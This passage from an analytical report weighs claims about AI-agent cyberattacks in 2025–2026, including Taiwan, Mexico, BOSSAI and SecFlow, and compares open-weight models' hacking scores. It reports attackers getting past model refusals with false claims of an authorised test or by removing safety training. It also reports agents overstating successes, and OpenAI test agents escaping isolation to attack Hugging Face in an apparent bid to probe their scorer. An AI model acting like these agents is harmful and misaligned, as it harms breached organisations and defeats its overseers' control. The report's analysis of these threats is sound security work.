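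The operators also had to check Claude's results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The six rounds of rechecking in the Taiwan system look like an attempt to have the agents do this checking too. If the rechecking worked as Dream describes, it is a more important advance on the 2025 campaign than the number of agents or the speed of the attack.

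Anthropic could see how the operators used Claude, so it had much better evidence of the human role than anyone has published for the Taiwan attack. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. AI agents do not need breaks, so this schedule suggests that the system depended on people. Klein also based the link to China on the choice of targets and on similarities to earlier Chinese operations, and said he could not disclose all the evidence.

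But a company's logs cover only its own model. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught the campaign only because it ran on Anthropic's platform.

### Doubts about the 2025 campaign

Anthropic's report drew some of the same criticism that Dream's did nine months later. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise and that existing security products could detect the techniques it described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research laboratories. Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cyber security agency CISA, credited the company for disclosing the attacks. But she noted that outsiders still did not know how often people had to intervene, or which tasks ordinary tools could have done just as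 well.

Anthropic also corrected the attack's speed in its summary. It first reported thousands of requests per second, then a day later changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is still faster than a person can type, but ordinary scanning programs can easily match it.

Some academics doubted the 80% to 90% estimate. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen calls the operation "a hybrid model" in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, and argues that existing frameworks and scripts could have saved a similar amount of work. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated. Mitrokotsa's phrase "a hybrid model" could also describe the Taiwanese ministry's view of the July attack.

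Klein accepted part of this criticism. He said that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part, and that the operation was not "fully automatic". He estimated that the same hacking would have taken a team of about ten people without AI.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner could watch them, and suggested they wanted to be seen. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, has a simpler explanation: he thinks the campaign looked more like a research project on using AI for espionage than a regular intelligence operation. In that case the group may not have cared much about secrecy, and would have had no reason to write its own hacking tools. Uren responds to Beaumont's point about familiar techniques by saying that the innovation was in the framework, which let one person do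 far more hacking.

Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at America's National Security Agency, gave a blunter reply at a conference in March 2026. Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026) sums up his reaction to the campaign as "it worked". That is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI-run attacks are still a future threat, because a spy who gets into even a few of 30 valuable targets has done well. But it does not answer Easterly's questions about how much the AI contributed.

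The doubts about the percentage matter less for the claim to be first, because the sceptics and Anthropic mostly disagree about how much of the work the AI did. Mitrokotsa accepts that it mapped networks, scanned for flaws, wrote attack code and collected passwords while people supervised the critical decisions.

Anthropic has since reported many similar cases. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the operating model of the 2025 campaign, with people still choosing the targets and reviewing what the agents took. In one theft, agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours.

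### The breaches in Mexico

Spanish-speaking attackers broke into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The security company Trend Micro learned the details from the attackers' carelessly configured server, which exposed their conversations with an AI agent. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* names the group SHADOW-AETHER-040 and identifies the model as Claude.

The agent helped at almost every stage. It opened hidden connections into the victims' networks, wrote scripts to scan them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and copied databases. It kept notes in a separate folder for each victim so it could resume unfinished work. The attackers told it they were running an authorised security exercise. When they identified the target as a government body, the agent frequently refused, and they had to try several times before this excuse worked.

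Trend Micro concluded that the attackers used the agent mainly as an assistant and did not fully hand over the operation to it. The attackers watched what it did, and interrupted and corrected it when it went off course. This conclusion is unusually well supported because the attackers' corrections appear in their conversations with the agent.

The campaign probably lasted longer than those nine days. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that, according to the company Gambit Security, the attackers breached nine agencies between December and mid-February, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as well as Claude. Trend Micro matched its group to one in two earlier public reports. Those reports are almost certainly about Gambit's case, so the counts of six and nine agencies probably describe the same campaign over different periods. Gambit reported 195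 million stolen identities, but Mexico has only about 130 million people, so that figure probably includes duplicates or people who have died.

SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* describes the attacker as one person, but Live Science refers to a small group. SC Media also reports that Claude Code executed about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers. Together with Trend Micro's account, this shows that an agent can issue most of the commands in an attack while people supervise it closely.

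Trend Micro could say much less about a similar campaign against Brazilian financial organisations in April 2026, for which it had no conversations. It found a model's step-by-step reasoning in attack scripts and inferred that an agent had taken part, but it could not identify the model.

### The 31-second correction

On 1 July 2026, the day the Taiwan operation began, the security company Sysdig described an AI agent that had wrecked a company's database and demanded a ransom. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) calls this the first documented case of a language model running a whole extortion operation.

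The agent first broke into a computer running Langflow, a free program for building AI applications, through a known flaw. That computer was apparently a decoy run by Sysdig, since Clark mentions planted text and files captured "inside the jail". This would explain how Sysdig could record every command the agent sent through it. From there the agent attacked a real database server elsewhere, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It displayed the encryption key once but never saved it, so paying the ransom would not have brought the records back.

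The clearest evidence that software was making the decisions is how the agent responded to a failed login. It had created an administrator account on the victim's server but could not log in to it. Clark thinks a missing component had left the account without a working password. Twelve seconds after the failed login, the agent tried a common default password and started preparing a simpler one of its own. Thirty-one seconds after the failure, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the faulty account and created a new one by a different method, and the next login worked.

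A person could hardly have read the error, worked out its cause and written that code in 31 seconds. A fixed script could have retried just as fast, but it would not normally change its method to suit the cause of the failure. Clark describes several other corrections of this kind among more than 600 commands. Dream could make a similar case for Taiwan by publishing a few failed steps and when the agents corrected them.

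The timing is weak evidence of what the operator did before the attack. Sysdig had no access to the agent's instructions and does not know where it got the administrator password for the database server, so the operator may have supplied it. Clark also could not tell whether the model had made up the payment details in the ransom note or the operator had provided them. The note's Bitcoin address appears as an example in technical documentation, so a language model could have learned it in training, but it also belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin.

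### An attack without a human attacker

A week after the Taiwan operation ended, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. METR's investigators could read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, but there was so much text that they relied heavily on AI to analyse it. The agents chose Hugging Face as a target themselves, which nobody has shown happened in Taiwan. They also went beyond the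 task OpenAI had given them, whereas the agents in Taiwan were apparently doing what their operators wanted.

### Which claims to be first hold up

The Taiwan operation was not the first AI-run attack. The campaign that used Claude took place more than nine months earlier, although it involved human approvals. Even if those approvals disqualify it, JADEPUFFER is another counterexample. Sysdig saw no sign of a person between the steps of that attack and made it public before the Taiwan operation ended.

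The Taiwan attack was not the first such attack on a government either. Anthropic had reported successful break-ins at government agencies in 2025, and the Mexican breaches were public by February 2026. An intrusion at Thailand's finance ministry also came to light before Dream published its report. Trey Ford of Bugcrowd, quoted by Tenable, said Taiwan was "not the first AI-driven government attack" but the first that people had heard about. He is right that there were earlier attacks, but Taiwan was the first people had heard about only if he meant attacks with much less human supervision than those in Mexico.

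The claim to be first with free software is harder to judge. The attackers in the 2025 campaign used free hacking tools, but they built their own framework and relied on a commercial model. The operators behind the Taiwan attack had less to build because Hermes Agent and OpenClaw are free, but nobody has identified their model, which may have been a paid service. Sysdig could not see which framework JADEPUFFER used, so that attack may have used a free one earlier. The man in Zhuhai had combined Hermes Agent with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but according to Tenable his confirmed data thefts came from manual work. Taiwan may therefore be the first known case of agents on free frameworks breaking into a government, though this claim covers only the tools, not how much the agents did by themselves.

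Earlier agents had also worked without step-by-step direction. Claude worked for hours between approvals in 2025, and JADEPUFFER corrected its own mistakes within seconds. Trend Micro's *TrendAI Reports Nation State Activity in H1 2026 APT Activity Roundup* (2026) describes an agent that China-aligned attackers used in the first half of 2026, which explored a victim's network and moved through it independently.

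The Taiwan attack may still be the first publicly described government break-in in which agents went from the first scan to copying data without asking anyone for approval. In the 2025 campaign, people approved the main transitions between stages, and in Mexico they regularly interrupted the agent. If the Taiwan agents guessed the passwords, used them on internal systems and copied the records without a person's permission at any step, they acted more independently than the agents in either earlier case. Kenny Huang's description of the attack as the first fully automated one on a government is accurate only if something like this happened.

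It is not known whether a person approved each of the twelve waves, and the ministry's reference to a hybrid attack suggests that people may have been involved. For the Taiwan operation to be the first, the Thai case would also have to turn out to be less autonomous. Until there is better evidence on both points, Lagonsin's phrase "one of the first documented cases" is better supported than a claim that it was the first. The word "documented" matters because the Taiwan operation became public only because Dream found the attackers' files, and other attackers may have been more careful with theirs.

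## Other attackers' files found in 2026

Dream discovered the Taiwan operation when it came across the attackers' files. At least six other attackers who used AI agents left files exposed in 2026, and the companies that found those files published accounts of what the agents did. Several accounts identify the AI model used, which Dream could not do, and most describe failures as well as break-ins.

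### Two other operations with Hermes Agent

An intrusion at Thailand's Ministry of Finance resembles the Taiwan operation in timing, target and software. Hunt.io, a company that searches the internet for attackers' servers, and Bob Diachenko, a security researcher and journalist, captured 585 files from a server in Hong Kong between 9 and 13 July. They describe the files in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), and think the activity began in mid to late June. The operator set Hermes Agent to run even dangerous commands without asking for permission.

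A folder of the agent's results held five logs. They record the agent looking for ways to gain fuller control of ministry computers, listing the programs on them and searching a folder of staff appraisals and personnel records going back to 2012. Hunt.io and Diachenko found no evidence that anyone copied the records. They could not tell how the attacker first got in, so a person may have gained access for the agent.

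The word "unattended" in their title refers to the permission setting, which let the agent act without a human approving each step. The operator still chose at least some of the tasks, and some logs indicate that the operator told the agent to go through the folder with the personnel records. The people who found the files also write that Hermes largely drove the attack, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, repeated this claim. The logs support it for the exploration of the network, but not for the original break-in.

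The Thai files do not show an agent making the first scan or copying data, so the case does not disprove the narrower claim that Taiwan came first.

Unit 42's report on the man in Zhuhai, who used the alias knaithe, contains a much fuller record of an agent picking its own targets. In that record, the agent failed every time. He ran Hermes Agent with a DeepSeek model and sent it instructions through the messaging service Telegram. Unit 42 reconstructed one session, from 7 May, in detail:

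1. The agent found 84 installations of Langflow, the program that JADEPUFFER also attacked, and identified one with a vulnerable version. Its attack failed because that installation did not have the settings the attack needed.
2. It judged Langflow a poor target, compared ten families of software and chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks. A search engine for internet-connected systems listed 25,209 installations in China.
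3. It sampled about 100 of these, checked roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions.
4. It could not break into any of the three, because the attack needed a form that anyone could use without logging in. It then scanned more than 50 others for such a form and found none.

The agent examined less than 1% of the 25,209 systems, so it did not really narrow them to three. Unit 42 finds its decision to work from a sample notable because it saved computing power. Unit 42 also estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. That seems too high for checking the version numbers of about 40 systems, which an ordinary script could do about as quickly. The comparison of ten software families is better evidence of judgement.

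UT Austin RSOC described this session as having a single human prompt. Unit 42 reported only that it could not recover any instruction after the first one.

Every confirmed breach came from attacks that knaithe ran by hand with ordinary tools. He stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. He may have had some help from AI with these attacks too. Unit 42 found signs that he had used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in the folders where he developed his attacks, but he had turned off its saved history. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believes was his.

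Unit 42 argues that the agent narrowly failed, because only the targets' settings stopped it. That seems generous, since requiring a login is a normal precaution. But the Taiwanese government had left out precautions like this, so the agents there may have succeeded where knaithe's failed mainly because their targets were easier.

### Systems that ran many agents

Other operators built larger systems. Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, published on 3 September 2026, describes a framework called SecFlow that turned short objectives into tasks for specialised agents. Each agent could run on Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba's Qwen or a DeepSeek model. The operator could switch models without rewriting the task, so the work could continue if one company closed the operator's account. Such a system may turn out to have used several models,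 and the same could be true of the Taiwan operation.

Hunt.io confirmed three break-ins, all in China. The most extensive was at the government of Beijing's Fengtai district, where the operator took 822 account records and some patients' health information, and created a new account with extra privileges. The operator also got into a platform that runs AI assistants for students, and gained full control of a university's campus card database. In Taiwan, the operator attacked the party history archives of the Kuomintang, one of the island's main political parties, but Hunt.io does not list this among the confirmed break-ins.

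The agents' share of the Fengtai break-in is uncertain. Hunt.io found the evidence on a different server from the one that held SecFlow's records, and it attributes the actions sometimes to "the operator" and sometimes to "the agent". The link to the agents is stronger for the student platform, because the records from it were on SecFlow's own server. Hunt.io says that the AI organised the work, but that the break-ins still relied on conventional scripts, leaked passwords and public attack code.

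The largest of these campaigns came to light in October. *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, by the security company VULONE, describes one operator who ran 66 operations against named organisations between 24 September and 14 October. A researcher's tip led VULONE to a server in Singapore that anyone could read. The operator's platform used Cairn, an open-source framework, to send out agents. The targets included Vietnam's defence ministry, Indonesia's State Intelligence Agency and Taiwan's parliament, as well as airlines, payment companies and bicycle brands.

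VULONE reports that 48 of the 66 operations reached some level of access. In six, the attacker had full control of a computer. In 39, the attacker could run commands with fewer privileges. In the other three, the attacker had only placed a small program on the server for sending it commands. Access does not mean that the attacker stole anything, and an organisation such as a defence ministry has many computers, some of which matter very little.

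The agents used an estimated 36.7 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, over twelve days of logged activity, or about three billion a day. Much of this was probably the same instructions and notes, sent again at each step. Even so, one operator could have read only a tiny part of it, so the agents must have made most of the small decisions. The operator kept them supplied with models through six subscription accounts and 16 identities on the coding service CodeBuddy, apparently to avoid paying full price.

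Talos, the research group of the networking company Cisco, found another open folder, which belonged to a Chinese-speaking attacker it calls UAT-10147. This attacker used AI mostly after breaking in, to fix failed attacks and automate the next steps. Talos calls the work "semi-autonomous". Talos found affected servers in Brazil, Bolivia, Canada, China and Vietnam. The folder also held a list of about 170,000 target web addresses, but the list doesn't show how many the attacker tried or breached.

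### BOSSAI and the arrests in Taiwan

A system called BOSSAI may be the most useful comparison for the July attack, because evidence about it came from both the attacker's server and a police investigation. Acronis described the system on 4 November. The server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations and the operator's commands, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). Acronis is highly confident that the operator was one person in Hualien, a city on Taiwan's east coast.

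He aimed his agents at hundreds of organisations in at least 11 countries. They got into systems or collected data at about ten of those organisations. In Taiwan they copied emergency dispatch records for seven districts of Taipei, with the time, type and street of each call. They also found a fire department platform that displayed patients' data from 2018, including heart readings, to anyone who visited it. They targeted five other organisations connected with the emergency services but got into only one, a supplier whose database still had its default password. As in the July attack, the agents mostly succeeded where a login was missing or a password was easy to guess.

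The system needed a lot of human work. Its agents could not communicate with each other, so the operator copied and pasted text between them by hand. Only nine of the system's twelve agents were active, according to Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026).

He also had trouble finding a model that would carry out attacks. Acronis reports that commercial models helped him build the infrastructure but refused to look for weaknesses or exploit them. Chinese open models also refused, and explained cyber law to him. Several models would not continue without proof that he had permission, which he did not provide. He ended up running models on his own computers with their safety training removed, but these were less capable and made more mistakes. The operators of the July attack got past refusals with a false claim of authorisation, so they may have used a more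 permissive model, made a more convincing claim or tried more often.

On 2 September, police in Taoyuan arrested a man suspected of falsely telling bereaved families that the authorities had sent him to help with the funeral. 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026) reports that investigators then looked into how he learned about deaths so quickly. Records of unusual connections to emergency systems led them to three men with technical backgrounds. A court ordered two of them detained, and prosecutors released the third on bail.

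Taiwan's Investigation Bureau says the three men ran BOSSAI through rented servers abroad and used it from April to take details of patients whose hearts had stopped before they reached hospital. 張 (2026) reports in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體* that they allegedly sold these details to funeral businesses, which could then reach the patients' families before their competitors. Taoyuan's fire department told reporters it had tightened the connections between its systems after a warning. The courts have not convicted anyone, and Radar Digital points out that neither Acronis nor the authorities have shown that all three suspects took part in every attack from the server.

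Acronis saw one operator and could only presume that he wanted money, while the police identified three suspects and a buyer. Acronis may still be right that one person did the hacking, but its 90,000 files were not enough to show who else was involved or what the data was for. Dream's 1,395 files from the July attack may also not show whether there was a customer.

The files may also leave out a successful break-in. Acronis found that the agents tried to guess logins for the National Fire Agency's single sign-on portal, but it did not confirm any access. The police say the suspects got into the agency's systems. They could have done so through another system, or outside the 12 days that Radar Digital says Acronis observed.

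### The cases compared with the July attack

| Case | Found by | Model | Success | Human role | Confirmation by the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's government, July | Dream | Unknown | 84 accounts opened internal systems; at least 2,564 personnel records copied | Built the system and set its aim; unclear during the four days | MODA confirmed an attack with AI agents, but none of Dream's figures |
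| Thai finance ministry | Hunt.io and Diachenko | Not identified | The agent explored ministry computers; no sign of data theft | Gave the agent tasks; may have done the break-in | None; the national response team acknowledged a warning |
| knaithe | Unit 42 | DeepSeek | No break-ins by the agent | Set the first task; ran every successful attack by hand | None reported |
| SecFlow | Hunt.io | Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek | Three confirmed break-ins, all in China | Set objectives; share of the break-ins unclear | None reported |
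| The 66 operations | VULONE | Not named in VULONE's summary | Some access in 48 | Ran the platform and kept it supplied with accounts | None in VULONE's summary |
| BOSSAI | Acronis | Mostly local models without safety training | Access or data at about ten of hundreds of targets | Carried results between agents by hand | The Investigation Bureau named BOSSAI |

Victims rarely confirm these breaches. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, notes that Thailand's finance ministry has not confirmed its breach, although the national response team acknowledged Hunt.io's warning on 15 July, the day it arrived. MODA's brief statement on the July attack is more than most of these cases have.

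The police investigation of BOSSAI also confirmed Acronis's account better than MODA's statement confirmed Dream's. The police started two months before Acronis published, and worked from the victims' connection records and a suspect's business. They could have taken the name BOSSAI from Acronis, but they could not have taken the whole case from it. MODA's statement may not be independent of Dream.

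Of the three operations that used Hermes Agent, only the Taiwan one has a published account of agents breaking in. That is a reason to examine Dream's account closely but not to dismiss it. The VULONE case suggests that by October a single operator with a free framework could use agents to break into dozens of systems.

### Agents that reported false successes

SecFlow is the clearest example of how one false finding can spread. An agent reported, without evidence, that it had exploited a flaw in a target's login software. The claim went into the shared notes, and the system assigned other agents to build on it. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, according to Hunt.io, but the system kept assigning tasks that assumed the claim was true.

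This happened although SecFlow's instructions required agents to run comparison tests, reproduce each result and collect evidence of its effects before accepting a finding. The six rounds of checking in the July attack may have let false findings through in the same way. Dream could test this by looking for repeated failures that all depend on a single earlier claim.

BOSSAI's agents made similar mistakes. They reported a nonexistent critical flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre, and Radar Digital says they sometimes recorded failed attempts as successful attacks. By contrast, knaithe's agent noted that it was stuck on Langflow and would probably fail on all 84 installations. The DeepSeek model it used is probably more capable than the ones BOSSAI's operator could run on his own computers, which may explain part of the difference.

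In the Thai files, Hunt.io and Diachenko found data that a ministry website sends to every visitor's browser, even without a login. They noted that this shows only that the attacker reached the page. VULONE drew on the platform's own task databases and logs, so its count of 48 depends partly on how accurate those records are.

### Targets and motives

These cases weaken the argument that the July attack's targets point to Chinese intelligence. The operator in the VULONE case also targeted Taiwan's parliament and systems linked to its justice ministry, but VULONE concluded that this operator was Chinese-speaking and wanted money, and found no evidence of state sponsorship. The operator also attacked a bicycle company in the same three weeks, so they were probably looking for anything they could sell.

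SecFlow shows how misleading one set of files can be. The first server that Hunt.io examined suggested an attacker who mainly targeted the governments of Taiwan and Indonesia, which would fit a Chinese spy. Hunt.io then found four more servers that used the same internet relay. One held the files from the Beijing district government. A hacker working for the Chinese state would have little obvious reason to steal patients' records there.

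Other Chinese-speaking attackers also hit Chinese systems. The agent that knaithe used searched for n8n installations in China, and Talos found affected servers there. All the known targets in the July attack were Taiwanese government bodies, their suppliers or energy companies. This narrower range is some evidence of a political purpose, or at least of a buyer with particular interests. The evidence would be stronger if investigators knew that the archive was the operators' only workspace.

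BOSSAI shows that an attack on Taiwan's public services can also come from inside Taiwan. The Investigation Bureau's suspects were allegedly working for undertakers, though the targets alone (emergency dispatch, a disaster-response centre and the national fire agency) might have led an analyst to suspect a foreign military preparing for a crisis.

### Which attackers get found

All these cases became public because somebody left files where others could read them. Attackers who protect their servers are missing from the evidence, and a well-run intelligence service is especially unlikely to appear in it. The missing attackers may also be more skilled than the ones who were exposed. If so, agents can do more for a capable operator than the known cases show.

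Carelessness is only part of the explanation. Unit 42 found that knaithe was fairly careful. He had emptied his attack folders after use and turned off Codex's saved history. His agent caused the leak when it responded to one of his messages by starting a file server in his main folder instead of an isolated one, which published his passwords, target lists and logs. Agents can make this mistake without their operators noticing, so attackers who use agents may get caught this way more often than attackers who don't. If so, the number of exposed servers would make AI's share of all hacking look larger than it is.

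The search methods add another bias. Hermes Agent's web panel is easy to recognise, and the program saves its results in files with predictable names. Hunt.io searched its records for these patterns and got about 5,900 matches for the panel and 575 for exposed result files. Many of these probably belong to ordinary users, since Hermes is one of the most popular agent frameworks. But an attacker who uses Hermes is easier to find than one who wrote a private framework. Its appearance in three of these operations, including the one in Taiwan, is therefore weak evidence that attackers prefer it.

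A typical success rate calculated from these cases would also be misleading, because the figures measure different things. The agent in the knaithe session broke into nothing, BOSSAI's agents got something from about ten targets out of hundreds, and VULONE's operator gained some access in 73% of operations. If VULONE's operator opened a project only after a scan had found a likely weakness, for example, a high success rate would be easy to achieve. Companies also choose which exposed servers to write about, and they have less reason to report on one where the agent achieved nothing.

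The companies that found these files all sell security products or services, as Dream does. Unit 42's report lists the Palo Alto Networks products that protect against the attacks it describes, and Hunt.io's reports end with an invitation to book a demonstration. This seems to have affected how the companies describe their findings more than the findings themselves. Unit 42 calls knaithe's system "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability", although the system's agent never broke into anything. But the same report makes that failure clear, and Acronis argues that people underreport how often agents fail.

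Hunt.io also published the attackers' internet addresses and the hashes of their files, so other investigators can look for the same activity. Others may also be able to check VULONE's findings, because computers at 19,307 internet addresses requested files from the Singapore server while it was open, and VULONE noticed at least one other party downloading the same databases. The July archive was apparently online too, so someone else may have a copy, but only Dream has said that it has one.

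## Tests of what freely available AI can do in hacking

Dream could not determine which AI model the attackers used in Taiwan, and nobody else has published an answer. The attackers may have paid for access to a model on a company's computers or run one that anyone can download. Which they did affects who could have noticed the attack and whether anyone can stop them from using the same model again. Tests of downloadable models help show whether any that existed by July were good enough to carry out the attack, but they cannot identify the model used.

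### The unidentified model

A company that hosts a model can notice misuse and step in, as Anthropic did during the 2025 espionage campaign. A developer that releases a model's weights (its trained parameters) permanently gives up that option. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, pass the model on and run it on private computers that nobody monitors.

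Some attackers fall between these two cases. The best open-weight models are too large for an ordinary personal computer, so many people pay a hosting company to run one for them. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai introduced in August, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A hosting company can close a hacker's account, but the hacker can then move to another company that offers the same model. Smaller models that fit on a home graphics card catch up with the best AI systems within a year or less, according to a 2025 estimate in *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI.

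The published details of the July attack offer few clues about which model the attackers used. None of the reports mentions a key to a hosting company's service, but the attackers may still have used a hosted model. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* notes that Hermes Agent needs no stored key if its model runs locally or if the user logs in to certain hosted models through a browser.

The operators' false claim that they were running an authorised security test is weak evidence that they used a hosted model. Somebody running a private copy could have removed the model's refusals, as BOSSAI's operator did, and would not have needed an excuse. But writing an excuse is easier than altering a model, so somebody with a private copy might have written one anyway.

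### Which layer made the attack possible

The attack system had three layers, and the model was only one of them.

| Layer | What the attackers used | What it did | What could have replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Unknown | Interpreted the portal's code and documents, and wrote commands | Another model of similar ability |
| Agent framework | Hermes Agent and OpenClaw | Ran the commands, kept notes and started sub-agents | Another public framework, or a private one |
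| Attack logic | A scoring layer that the operators added | Ranked the attack chains and assigned agents to them | A person choosing the next step |

The other two layers needed a model to work, but several models may have been good enough. Losing access to one might only have delayed the attackers while they tried another. The framework was even easier to replace, since the attackers in the 2025 campaign had built their own.

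The attack's scoring logic, which Tenable describes as "Bayesian decision engines", probably contributed little to the individual break-ins, because an agent that has just guessed a password doesn't need a formula to try it on other systems. The scoring may have mattered more for keeping up to eight agents on useful tasks for four days. AISI could not tell whether the models in its longer tests got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going. If planning was the problem, similar scoring logic could help the same model get considerably further.

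Researchers could separate these contributions by building a copy of the Taiwanese systems and running several models against it, with and without the scoring layer, but nobody has published such a test. On present evidence, the attack needed a capable model and easy targets, while the free frameworks mostly saved the operators work. The man in Zhuhai used Hermes Agent with a DeepSeek model, and his agent did not break into any systems.

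### Hermes Agent and OpenClaw as products

Hermes Agent and OpenClaw are open-source, so anyone may change their code and build on it. Hermes Agent connects to about 20 messaging services and can run on a user's own computer or a rented one. OpenRouter, a model marketplace, ranks agents by the amount of text they process each day, and Hermes Agent recently overtook OpenClaw in that ranking.

The agents can search files, query databases and run scripts, which helps hackers as well as office workers. The framework runs a script that tries a list of passwords in the same way as one that renames a folder of photographs. OpenClaw's users have also built a very large library of "skills", files of instructions for particular tasks. The OpenRouter ranking doesn't show what people use the agents for, but hackers are almost certainly a small minority.

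Neither project's developers can cut off somebody who runs a private copy. Restricting the frameworks would do little to stop a skilled attacker, because the basic cycle both run is simple to program. Restrictions would also inconvenience the larger number of people who use the frameworks to manage their calendars.

### What downloadable models could do by July

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, fifteen days before the attack began. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time, both overall and in hacking (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The operators may have started building their system before GLM-5.2 came out, but Hermes Agent's users can easily change models.

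CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version of that software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39%, GPT-5.5 71% and Mythos Preview 66%. CAISI had turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them than these scores suggest.

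AISI used 70 shorter tasks that test particular skills, such as attacking websites or breaking weak encryption. It gave each model five attempts at each task. The tasks fall into four levels of difficulty:

- 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience
- 25 for people with roughly one to three years of experience
- 19 for people with three to ten years
- 8 for experts with more than ten years

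GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every level as the best closed models from February 2026, four months older.

### Tests on a simulated company network

AISI's longer tests are closer to a real intrusion. In one called "The Last Ones", a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

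GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Two weeks after the Taiwan attack, the Chinese company Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole test attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models.

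With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate would be useful to an attacker with many possible targets. At a true rate of 10%, someone who attacked ten similar networks would have a 65% chance of at least one complete success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), if the attempts were independent.

AISI estimates that one attempt at these attacks, using 100 million tokens, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either of two Claude models. The Taiwan system ran at most 96 sub-agent tasks, which would mean eight agents with one task each in all twelve waves. At 100 million tokens per task, the total would have been about $4,400 with GLM-5.2, $110 with DeepSeek and $8,200 with Claude. Nobody has published the real token count, but an individual could have afforded any of these sums, so the cost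 of running the agents doesn't help determine whether a state was behind the attack.

### How far open-weight models trail

AISI concluded that the two leading open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is similar. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

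The size of the gap depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure comes from the model's developer, Z.ai, which had a reason to publicise it. Z.ai's own results put GLM-5.3 behind both models on ExploitBench.

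GLM-5.3 can also attack widely used software. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested it on Firefox security fixes that the browser's developer had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could steal files and saved passwords from someone who only opened a malicious web page. Building them is much harder than guessing a password from a staff number. GLM-5.3 came out too late to be used in the July attack.

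### How the tests compare with the July attack

The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-defended real one. Nobody is watching it or trying to remove the intruder, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The designers also deliberately included a route to the goal, which a real network may not have.

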